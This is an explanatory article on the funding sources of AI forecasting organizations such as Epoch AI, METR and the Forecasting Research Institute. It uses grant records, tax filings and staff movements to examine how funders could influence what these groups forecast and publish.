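# Funding, independence and conflicts of interest at AI forecasting organizations

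## What are AI forecasting organizations, and what is a conflict of interest?

AI forecasting organizations publish forecasts of AI progress, or the measurements those forecasts are based on. Most are small nonprofits. A handful produce most of the public figures on how fast AI is improving and when it might reach a given level of ability. Their money comes from a few philanthropists, from governments and paying clients, and in some cases from the companies whose AI models they measure. This raises the question of whether funders influence the published figures, and how an outsider could tell.

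### The main organizations

Epoch AI collects data on AI models, chips and supercomputers, runs a public dashboard of test results, and builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, commissioned the best known of these, a private set of hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organization is committed to sharing what the data show without tailoring it to a narrative.

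METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Its main product is a chart of "time horizons". METR hired skilled programmers to do a set of software tasks, timed them, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

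Other groups collect forecasts from people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels of specialists and skilled forecasters and, according to its *About FRI* page, builds on the work of its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock. Tetlock wrote the book that brought fame to "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at putting probabilities on world events. He also co-founded Good Judgment, a consulting firm that offers forecasts from nearly 200 superforecasters, by subscription or on questions a client poses, according to its *Forecasting Services* page. Metaculus is an online platform that combines its users' predictions into a single forecast. Clients can sponsor a tournament there or hire its "Pro Forecasters". It became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, and Metaculus (2022) gave its work with nonprofits, foundations and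 public agencies as the reason.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who publish at the main AI venues. Its surveys had 352 respondents in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. The AI Futures Project builds forecasting models and writes scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how the coming years might go. Its best-known scenario is *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI.

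These groups also rely on one another's work. The AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a remark Nathan Witkin quotes in his critique of the test, *Against the METR graph*. An error in one group's measurements can therefore end up in another group's forecast.

These small organizations have a large audience. AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart closely, and AI companies compete for the top score on it, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which put METR's staff at about 30 people. Governments use this work too. The UK's Department of Science, Innovation and Technology has repeatedly hired Epoch AI to inform its policy decisions, and METR has a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. Many readers draw conclusions that the figures don't support.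 People have cited METR's chart on job losses and the chance of an AI takeover, but it measures neither, and its tasks cover programming and AI research.

### Conflict of interest as a risk

The standard definitions of a conflict of interest come from medicine, which has dealt with these questions for longer. The usual starting point is *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), in which the political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished a professional's primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from secondary interests such as financial gain. He defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

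The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, adjusted this definition in 2009. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, its committee replaced "tends to" with the idea of risk, defining a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence. Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anyone is influenced, so identifying one is a judgment about the situation and not about the person's character. A forecaster with shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest even if every forecast she makes is scrupulous.

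People in that position tend to answer that outsiders should judge them by their motives or the quality of their work. The committee rejected both replies. Outsiders can seldom establish motives, and a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive. Most people who depend on the work cannot judge its quality, and those who can may only manage it after the harm has happened. The committee also considered public confidence, since readers may reject even sound research if it comes from a compromised setting.

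Conflicts of interest vary in severity. The committee assessed the likelihood of undue influence by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. It assessed the possible harm by the importance of the primary interest, the number of people affected, and how accountable the professional is. How much a grant matters depends on the recipient's budget, so a grant that would be a small part of a university's income could be most of a small forecasting group's. Forecasters also have wide discretion, because there is no standard procedure for predicting when a technology will be invented.

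Secondary interests can be financial, personal or intellectual. Financial interests include salaries, grants, consulting fees and shares. Personal interests include friendships, career prospects and the wish for status. An intellectual interest is an attachment to a belief or a school of thought, such as a forecaster's public reputation for predicting that powerful AI will come soon.

Researchers disagree on whether intellectual interests count as conflicts of interest. The US Office of Research Integrity holds that non-financial conflicts are common throughout academic research. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) argue that if every conviction counts as a conflict, conflicts seem unavoidable and nobody manages the ones that could be managed. They offer three rules of thumb for identifying a conflict of interest: it can in principle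 be removed (a scientist can sell shares but cannot undo her training), it produces bias in a consistent direction, and its effects can extend well beyond one person. They begin with a 2005 Scottish tobacco case in which the judge considered a smoker's unpaid experts more biased than the company's paid ones, because the unpaid experts had devoted their careers to the subject.

Their distinction is useful, but it fits AI forecasting less well than drug trials. Under their rules, a single forecaster's belief about AI is just an interest. But if a foundation holds the same belief and pays the salaries at several forecasting groups, its opinion is tied to the staff's income and has much wider influence than one person's could. The direction of the bias is also harder to predict. A drug company wants its drug to work, while an AI developer might want a high capability score to attract investors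 or a low one to calm regulators. Both AI enthusiasts and people who fear a catastrophe have eagerly cited the same rising line in METR's results.

An organization can have one kind of independence and lack another. Financial independence from a company means taking none of its money. Editorial independence means having the right to decide what to publish and what it says, whoever pays. Under Bero and Grundy's test, researchers should refuse an industry sponsor that has any say over a project's design, conduct or dissemination. METR takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts free access to the companies' models, including large amounts of free usage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the companies that has supplied this access. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did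 not adequately support its own conclusion. METR also criticized the sample size and framing of a survey on which Anthropic had relied. The free access did not prevent this public criticism, but one case cannot show whether it softens METR's other judgments.

A funding effect, unlike a conflict of interest, is a statistical association across many studies between who paid for the research and what the researchers concluded. Bero and Grundy report such effects for drug, tobacco, food and chemical companies. A funding effect can arise because the money sways the researchers or because the funder picks researchers who already agree with it (a selection effect), and in both cases the published record favours the funder.

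### Where a payer could affect a forecast

Bero (2018), in *Meta-research matters*, notes that bias can enter research at its design, its conduct or its publication. For a forecast it helps to divide the process more finely:

- who gets hired or funded
- which question the forecasters answer
- what data they can see
- how they analyse the data
- what they publish
- how they word it

In a hypothetical case, a small group forecasts the year in which an AI system will translate a novel well enough to publish, and a company that sells translation software pays for the work. The company would like an early date, because that would help it raise money.

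Before any forecasting happens, the company has to choose between two groups that have applied. The head of one has argued in print for 2029, and the head of the other for the 2040s. The company picks the first group. The published date will probably be earlier than if it had picked the second, even though nobody has changed their view or altered a number.

The phrase "well enough to publish" also needs a test. The test could be that ordinary readers cannot tell a machine-translated chapter from a human-translated one, or that a publisher prints the whole book without an editor changing a word. AI could pass these two tests many years apart, and journalists would report either date as the year AI learned to translate novels.

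The company also gives the group access to its newest model, but only for translating French into English, where the model does best. Limited access constrains groups that study AI companies from outside. In autumn 2026 METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using internal data that the company supplied. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed over a year. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the company's redactions limited how far METR could share its more detailed estimates. Companies may have good reasons to redact, such as protecting trade secrets, but readers then see only what the company allows.

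The translation group then fits a trend to its data. Fitting the last two years gives 2030, fitting the last six gives 2037, and a competent statistician could defend either window. Real measurements leave similar room for judgment. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for one Claude model was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The payer's preference can affect the result even if nobody cheats. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* page warns that unintentional bias in choosing data and statistical methods can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because people do not know they have it.

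If the contract lets the company read drafts and object, the organization may never publish its 2037 analysis. Epoch AI has faced a similar problem. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that Epoch was considering testing AI models before their release, which would bring it closer to the developers, but worried that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

The group's last choice is how to word the result. If its central estimate is 2031, with an 80 percent range from 2028 to 2050, it could accurately write either "AI could translate novels by 2028" or "AI may need until 2050". A dispute over wording broke out in February 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked, among other things, when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post made the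 superforecasters sound "bullish", while the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it had a stake in the answer too.

### Why long-range forecasts are more exposed

Weather forecasters also have funders, but they find out the next day whether it rained. In an article from the Harvard Kennedy School, Tetlock names calibration and resolution as the two properties of good forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. Resolution is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low probabilities to things that don't. Both can only be judged over a long record of forecasts.

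Suppose a forecaster keeps saying 70 percent when the true chance is 60 percent. After *n* independent forecasts, the share that come true has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*). Detecting the error of 0.10 at two standard errors therefore takes about 96 forecasts. A weather service makes that many such forecasts within a year or two, but a group that forecasts the arrival of human-level AI gets one outcome, perhaps decades later, when its forecasters may have left and its funder may have closed.

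Forecasters know that long-run forecasts are hard to check. At its launch, the Forecasting Research Institute listed long-run and unobservable outcomes among the problems it meant to work on, and its research aims include ways of "resolving unresolvable questions". It also works on incentives for truthful long-run forecasts, which would be unnecessary if forecasters were quickly penalized for bad ones.

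Some checks arrive early, because a long-range forecast usually implies something about next year, but people can dispute the results more easily than they can dispute whether it rained. In autumn 2026 Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that *AI 2027* had greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could handle, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google. At about the same time, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's findings on Anthropic to mean that progress was several months ahead of the same scenario. Naam looked at the length of tasks and Mowshowitz at the speed of research, so both could be right about their own measure.

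Some of these organizations produce work that is easier to check than others. Another laboratory can rerun a benchmark within weeks if it has the problems and access to the model, so an inflated score may be discovered. Nobody can check a forecast for 2045 against the outcome until then. Companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and governments are writing rules, based on forecasts that nobody can yet verify.

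## Who pays for AI forecasting?

A few donors pay for much of the public forecasting of AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Since 2022, Coefficient Giving has awarded a total of about $71 million to Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process whose main funder is the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, gives much smaller sums to METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project.

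Outsiders can piece together the funding from the groups' own donor lists, funders' grant databases, and American nonprofits' annual tax returns. These records are enough to estimate how much of Epoch AI's money comes from one funder, but not to do the same for METR, which has more donors.

### Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

Epoch AI has been close to its main funder, Open Philanthropy, from the start. When its seven founders announced the group in 2022, Epoch named Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator, and one of its two advisers, Tom Davidson, worked there. The first grant, $1.96 million, came that June, according to Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. Rethink Priorities was the new group's fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that takes in money and handles administration for a project that isn't yet set up to do so itself.

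Epoch used that grant to build a staff of 13, many of them part-time, and then sought $6.07 million to cover the two years from October 2023. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded it $6.92 million, more than it had sought. Later grants were $4.1 million, then $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

Nearly all of this is general support, which Epoch can spend as it sees fit, although the funder still decides whether to renew it. The exceptions are $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers, $600,000 for computing, $70,000 for improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark, and an early $188,558 for what Open Philanthropy called "worldview investigations". Together they make up about 7.5% of what Coefficient Giving has awarded to Epoch.

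Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $6.3 million in December 2022. In February 2025 it made two more grants to the institute, worth $10.08 million over three years, for research on the science of forecasting and on making forecasts more useful for high-stakes policy. The work includes estimating existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and finding early warning signs of them, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*.

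Open Philanthropy has also funded specific projects at the institute. The largest project grant, awarded in 2024, was $1.07 million over two years for a panel of experts who forecast AI capabilities, adoption and economic effects. Open Philanthropy filed this grant under risks from advanced AI, whereas the general support came from its forecasting program. It also gave $150,000 for a project bringing together forecasters who disagree about AI, $60,000 for a study of accuracy in past forecasting competitions, and a $75,000 prize for the write-up of a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Including the general support, these grants total about $17.7 million.

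The 2025 general support from this one funder comes to $3.36 million a year. That is more than twice the institute's total expenses in 2023, which were $1.4 million according to Intellispect's *Forecasting Research Institute*, which draws on tax filings.

Metaculus received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and is also paid by clients. AI Impacts has also received Open Philanthropy grants, though much smaller ones. Good Judgment, by contrast, is a business that sells its forecasts to clients.

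### METR and the AI Futures Project

METR's first funding on an institutional scale came from the Audacious Project, a program at the conference organization TED that brings wealthy donors together to back large projects. In October 2024, the program raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous AI capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

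The Audacious Project's funders include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott, the Skoll Foundation and Emerson Collective, none of whom is known mainly for an interest in AI. METR did not say in its announcement which of them paid for Canary.

METR's other donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and foundations such as Pew, Packard, Sijbrandij and Schmidt Sciences. METR also thanks the UK government's AI Security Institute, SFF, two pooled funds (Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden), and several named individuals, including Dylan Field and Geoff Ralston. The list doesn't mention Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so Coefficient Giving may still have donated. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

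METR has become stricter about whose money it takes. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in a 2025 fundraising post (*ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*) that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR now bans these gifts, including donations made at an employee's direction, according to its *Why donate?* page.

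Under the stricter rule, METR turns away some of the people most able and willing to donate, even though it has to compete with AI developers on salaries. Barnes explained that METR needs people who understand how the latest models are trained, and that these people could otherwise work at the developers, where pay was rising steeply.

The AI Futures Project relies on SFF and one major individual donor whom it does not name. In September 2025 it announced a $1.44 million grant from SFF and another $3.05 million from private donors, according to *AI Futures Project* (2025) on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. SFF's grant was about 32% of the combined $4.49 million, and SFF also promised to match the next $500,000 in donations. The unnamed donor's share is unknown because the $3.05 million came from more than one person. Readers also cannot check whether that donor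 has investments in AI.

The table lists the main sums. Where a cell gives no amount, the organization has not made one public.

| Organization | Funder | Amount and date | Type of support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $47.8M, June 2022 to October 2026 | Mostly general support | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | SFF and Jaan Tallinn | $1.2M, January 2025 to October 2026 | General support | Epoch AI |
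| METR | Audacious Project | About $17M, October 2024 | Grant for testing AI systems, alongside RAND | METR |
| METR | Foundations, pooled funds, individuals, UK AI Security Institute | Not public | Donations and grants | METR |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | $6.3M, December 2022 | Grant | Open Philanthropy's grants database |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | $1.07M over two years, 2024 | Grant for the AI expert panel | Open Philanthropy |
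| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | $10.08M over three years, February 2025 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | Open Philanthropy | $5.5M, 2022 | Grant | Open Philanthropy's grants database |
| AI Futures Project | SFF | $1.44M, September 2025 | Grant | Manifund |
| AI Futures Project | Private donors | $3.05M, September 2025 | Donations | Manifund |
| Good Judgment | Clients | Not public | Subscriptions and commissioned forecasts | Good Judgment |

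### How much of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving?

Epoch AI publishes more about its donors than most of these groups, so it is the best case for working out a figure. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Funders* page listed nine grants from Coefficient Giving:

| Date | Purpose, where stated | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | | $1,960,000 |
| February 2023 | | $188,558 |
| April 2023 | | $6,922,565 |
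| April 2024 | | $4,132,488 |
| March 2025 | FrontierMath improvements | $70,000 |
| April 2025 | | $8,500,000 |
| March 2026 | Data center tracker | $2,740,000 |
| July 2026 | Computing | $600,000 |
| October 2026 | | $22,732,096 |
| Total | | $47,845,707 |

The other gifts with stated amounts add up to $2,211,000. They are $646,000 from SFF, $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn personally, $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah, $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, $165,000 from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and $100,000 each from Girish Sastry and Carl Shulman. Coefficient Giving's share is therefore

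47,845,707 / (47,845,707 + 2,211,000) = 47,845,707 / 50,056,707 ≈ 95.6%.

Tallinn is also SFF's main funder, so he is connected to more than half of the remainder. Coefficient Giving, SFF and Tallinn together account for about 98% of the total.

The October 2026 grant is 47.5% of everything Coefficient Giving has awarded to Epoch, and it pays mostly for work that Epoch has yet to do. Excluding it gives a better idea of who paid for Epoch's existing research. The share then falls to 91.9%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that grant.

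The 95.6% is a share of Epoch's listed gifts, not its whole income. The biggest omission is probably contract work. Epoch lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office and the hedge fund Bridgewater among its clients, but doesn't publish what they paid. These fees may be substantial, since Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. The figure also leaves out returns on Epoch's investments and a December 2025 gift from Schmidt Sciences, whose amount Epoch doesn't give.

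Epoch doesn't list gifts below $70,000 either, but these are unlikely to change the share much. Twenty gifts of just under $70,000 would add about $1.4 million and lower the share to 93%. Some unlisted gifts are much smaller. According to Manifund's *Epoch AI* profile, Epoch's appeal there raised $5,975 from five donations, the largest of them $5,000.

An organization can also change whether it classifies funding as a gift or a contract. An earlier version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* listed Sentinel Bio's support for tracking biological AI models under collaborations, next to the work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The current version lists it under donations. The sum is too small to change the result, but reclassifying a larger contract could.

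Funding for a single year is also hard to determine because sources can date the same grant differently. Epoch dates the $4,132,488 grant to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives an award date of February 2025 and says the money covers two years. Depending on the date used, Epoch received either $4.1 million or nothing from its main funder in 2024. Adding up all the years avoids this problem, but it mixes money that Epoch spent long ago with money it will spend later.

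In its Manifund application, Epoch reportedly gave a lower figure for Open Philanthropy's share of its funding, about 75%. This second-hand figure could be consistent with the donor list. The Manifund donations date from around the end of 2024, close to the earlier list, whose latest entries are from January 2025. On that list, Open Philanthropy had given $13.2 million out of $14.5 million, or 91%. For Open Philanthropy's share of all income to be 75%, Epoch would have needed about $3.1 million from other sources, such as contracts and unlisted gifts. This is possible, since Epoch was already working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government. The 75% could also refer to a single year or to a budget.

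By November 2026, the same reconciliation would require about $13.7 million of unlisted income. Epoch may have earned that much, but it has published nothing showing that it did. Its donor funding has also become more concentrated, with Coefficient Giving providing about 97% of the money added to Epoch's list since the earlier version.

One reason for this may be that smaller donors expect the large ones to pay. On Manifund's page for Epoch's appeal, *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, one donor praised Epoch's work warmly but gave only a token amount, saying this wasn't their comparative advantage as a funder. On the AI Futures Project's page, Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, expected Open Philanthropy and SFF to fund it amply. He still made a small donation because he thought independent gifts helped diversify a group's income. If many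 donors reason like the first one, a group can end up with one dominant funder even if it would prefer several.

### Why METR's share is harder to calculate

METR's longer list of donors suggests that it depends less on any one of them, and METR cites its wide range of independent donors as a safeguard for its work. But the list doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on each donor. A group that gets $1 million from each of fifteen donors could publish the same list as a group that gets $14 million from one donor and small gifts from the other fourteen.

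The $17 million awarded to METR through the Audacious Project may well have been a large part of its early income. METR's revenue in the 2024 fiscal year was about $14 million, according to GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, a charity-rating page based on tax filings. METR's announcement gave no payment schedule, so the award's share of 2024 revenue is unknown. If half of the $17 million had counted as income that year, it would have made up about 60% of the total.

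That would still differ from Epoch's position. The Audacious Project pools money from several foundations and individuals, so its support doesn't necessarily depend on one couple's views about AI. But pooling also hides the original donor, as it does with METR's support from Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. METR names the fund, and a reader would have to look elsewhere to find out whose money it was.

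### What tax returns can and cannot fill in

Nonprofits' tax returns are public in the United States and can help fill in the missing amounts, but for these groups they can also mislead. Epoch's 2024 return reports revenue of $180,010, of which $80,010 was gifts and $100,000 was payment for services, according to Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*. It also reports no pay for any of the four officers. These numbers are far too low for a group with millions of dollars in grants. The return was the first for a newly created legal entity, and most of Epoch's money that year probably still went through its fiscal sponsor. Treating the $180,010 as Epoch's full income would imply that it earned more from services than from donors, but its own list of gifts strongly suggests the opposite.

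In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had revenue of $235,000 and expenses of $1.4 million. This gap may be a result of accounting rules rather than a sign of serious financial trouble. American nonprofits generally record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor commits to it. If the institute recorded most of its December 2022 grant that way, it would have spent 2023 drawing on money it had already counted as revenue in 2022.

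Public tax returns don't identify the AI Futures Project's major donor or show how much each of METR's donors gave. Nonprofits report their large contributors to the tax authorities, but the public copy usually leaves out the names. In Epoch's 2024 return, the contributors' names and the amounts of their contributions are all marked as restricted.

Metaculus and Good Judgment don't publish this kind of return because they are companies, and the requirement applies to tax-exempt organizations. A foundation's grant to Metaculus can still appear in the foundation's database, as the $5.5 million did. A company that pays for a forecasting tournament or a private forecast usually has no such database, so the public learns the fee only if one of the two sides publishes it.

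## What follows from depending on one dominant funder?

Epoch AI would lose nearly all its listed donations if Coefficient Giving stopped supporting it, and Epoch's staff can know this without being threatened. Dependence on one funder can also shape a field even when nobody fears losing money, for example by affecting which topics get funded and who gets hired. Each of these mechanisms would leave different evidence for an outsider to find.

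### Fear of losing the grant

A grantee might soften or omit a finding that it expects its funder to dislike. The larger the funder's share of the budget, the more money the grantee risks by displeasing it. If a report cut the chance of renewal by 10 percentage points, a group with 95.6% of its gifts from that funder, like Epoch, would lose 9.6% of its expected gifts. For a group with 32%, which was SFF's share of the AI Futures Project's 2025 funding, the loss would be 3.2%. If the funder withdrew entirely, the second group might survive by laying off staff, while the first would probably have to close.

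Long grants ease this pressure. The Forecasting Research Institute's general support from 2025 covers three years, so for much of that time it can publish without facing a renewal decision soon. Uncertainty makes the pressure worse. Coefficient Giving told applicants in its *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI tools that help people forecast and reason, that it would usually give no feedback on rejected proposals. An applicant who was rejected after publishing an awkward result could not tell whether the result had led to the rejection.

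If fear of losing funding affects what grantees publish, they will probably shift their conclusions towards the funder's opinions as a renewal approaches, tone down their drafts before publication, and criticize the funder less than other people do. But outsiders rarely see drafts, and a grantee that never criticizes its funder may simply have no complaint.

### The funder's choice of topics

A funder can change what the public knows about AI by choosing which subjects to fund, without affecting any single result. The work Coefficient Giving supported through its Forecasting Fund included tournaments on its own focus areas and projects to promote forecasting in high-stakes decisions, particularly about global catastrophic risks (disasters that could strike humanity as a whole, such as an engineered pandemic). In its call for proposals, it counted a focus on these risks in an applicant's favour,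 although it expected only a minority of projects to address them directly.

Under this mechanism, grantees' work should follow the funder's priorities as they change. The Forecasting Research Institute has spent most of its funding on forecasts about AI or on automating forecasting. This fits the pattern, but the institute may well have chosen AI anyway, since many governments and companies want forecasts about it. It would be better evidence if a group dropped a subject soon after the funder lost interest in it, while the group's readers still wanted it covered.

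### Selection of like-minded groups

A funder that expects AI to transform the world soon may pick forecasters who already agree. Their forecasts would then be the same before and after the first grant, whereas forecasters who feared losing funding might change theirs. Readers can check this by looking up what a group's founders wrote before the first grant. It is harder to check whether funded groups hold a narrower range of views than unsuccessful applicants, because grant databases list only the recipients.

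Shared training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Benjamin Tereick, who has led the Forecasting Fund since 2023, previously studied incentives and aggregation methods for long-term forecasts at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, according to Coefficient Giving's *Benjamin Tereick*. Hiring him made sense because he can judge technical proposals that most grantmakers couldn't, but people who have spent years on a method are more likely than others to think it deserves money.

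### Staff who move between funder and grantee

Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving specialists in AI strategy, left in 2025. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that organizations such as METR could be an excellent place for this kind of research, and that Coefficient Giving could support it in some cases. Cotra now works at METR on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. She led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety program in 2024 and contributed to its AI giving strategy in 2025, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*.

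A grantmaker who hopes to work for a grantee might judge its applications less strictly. A grantee that hires a former grantmaker gains an employee who has friends among the people deciding its funding. If either happened often, grants should grow around the time of such moves. Cotra's case can't show this, because METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving among its donors, but it does show how closely the two groups' staff overlap. Berger cited METR's time horizons in the same letter when explaining why he had come to expect continued fast progress in AI.

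Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was an unpaid adviser to METR but is no longer affiliated with it, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*. When he left Open Philanthropy for a think tank, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he had overseen grants in the past but no longer did much grantmaking. Grantees who don't know that someone in his position has mostly stopped making grants may still defer to him.

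Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* that many of its staff have close personal ties to organizations that benefit from its grants, and argues that these ties also give staff useful information. Berger disclosed in a footnote to his letter that his wife had joined MATS, a grantee that trains AI safety researchers. In a field this small, the people who know enough to judge a proposal have often worked with the applicant.

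### The closure of the Forecasting Fund

AI forecasting groups have few other funders to turn to if their main funder dislikes a finding or loses interest in a subject. Some unwelcome findings may therefore never get a follow-up study, and research on some subjects may stop. If so, groups are likely to shut down or change subject soon after the funder leaves, even when people still use their work. The end of the Forecasting Fund in 2026 is a partial test of this.

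The fund was large for this field. A participant in a later online debate put its 2025 grants at $15.9 million. If that total includes all of the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year, $10.08 million award, about 63% of the money went to one organization.

In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving planned to award $8 million to $10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Applications closed on February 6, 2026. On February 25 it announced that it was winding down the fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. By March 30 the fund was inactive. Coefficient Giving said it would continue to make "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

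Neither notice gives a reason for closing the fund. A shortage of money is unlikely, because Berger wrote on March 12 that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026. The closure fits a shift towards AI at Coefficient Giving, which raised its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Disappointment with forecasting may also have contributed, as Berger remarked that AI models were reaching benchmark scores much faster than most superforecasters or specialists had predicted. Nothing public suggests that Coefficient Giving closed the fund because a grantee had published something unwelcome.

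The largest grantees have fared well. The Forecasting Research Institute's general support runs until about early 2028, and Epoch AI received its biggest grant yet in October 2026.

QURI, a small nonprofit that makes software for estimating uncertain quantities, had received money from Coefficient Giving and several other funders. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, its founder announced that it would stop new research and software development, and that he was leaving for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. He mentioned tight computing budgets and his worry that powerful AI might arrive soon. In the comments he added that QURI's kind of work had become hard to fund. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had taken an interest in such work, as had the Forecasting Fund later, but both closed fairly quickly. His account fits a shortage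 of funders, although he might have taken the DeepMind job anyway.

Another of QURI's funders, the Long-Term Future Fund, is also shutting down, as its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF*. Its successor will concentrate on AI safety and governance and back forecasting as a supporting field, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Coefficient Giving hasn't abandoned forecasting outside its AI fund either. In March, a University of Washington research center posted a call for proposals that still listed forecasting among the areas in which the funder would pay for courses, fellowships and conferences (CSDE, *Coefficient Giving*, 2026).

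Much of the remaining money is for forecasting as a part of AI work. A group that forecasts AI progress has a good chance of getting some of it, but a group that forecasts elections or wars has lost its most obvious funder. Coefficient Giving is also raising more from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025. This makes it less dependent on the couple behind Good Ventures, but a forecasting group still has to convince the same grantmakers.

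### The argument over whether forecasting deserves the money

After the closure, Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued that donors should go further and stop funding forecasting. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he estimated that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The total is rough, and he promised a correction after the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, denied having received the millions he attributed to it.

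Abramovitch thinks so much spending should have produced visible results. Charities can point to lives saved from malaria or hens freed from cages, but he saw little evidence that forecasts had led to better decisions. He gave a cultural explanation for the continued funding: people in this community enjoy forecasting as a game, and it lets them feel they are improving the world's reasoning. If he is right, selection affects whether forecasting gets funded at all, as well as which groups get funded, since donors and forecasters share an enthusiasm for forecasting.

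The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive defended the field in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop*. He said the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but he could share few details. One of his public examples was that the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk had helped inspire Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, to call for better AI benchmarks. Forecasters expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. The institute has also done commissioned research to guide Coefficient Giving's grants.

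Later in the discussion, he explained that for confidentiality reasons the institute shares its case studies mainly with its funders, who assess how valuable the work was. So the public can't check the best evidence that the grants were worthwhile, and the funders who can check it have their own reasons to think they chose well.

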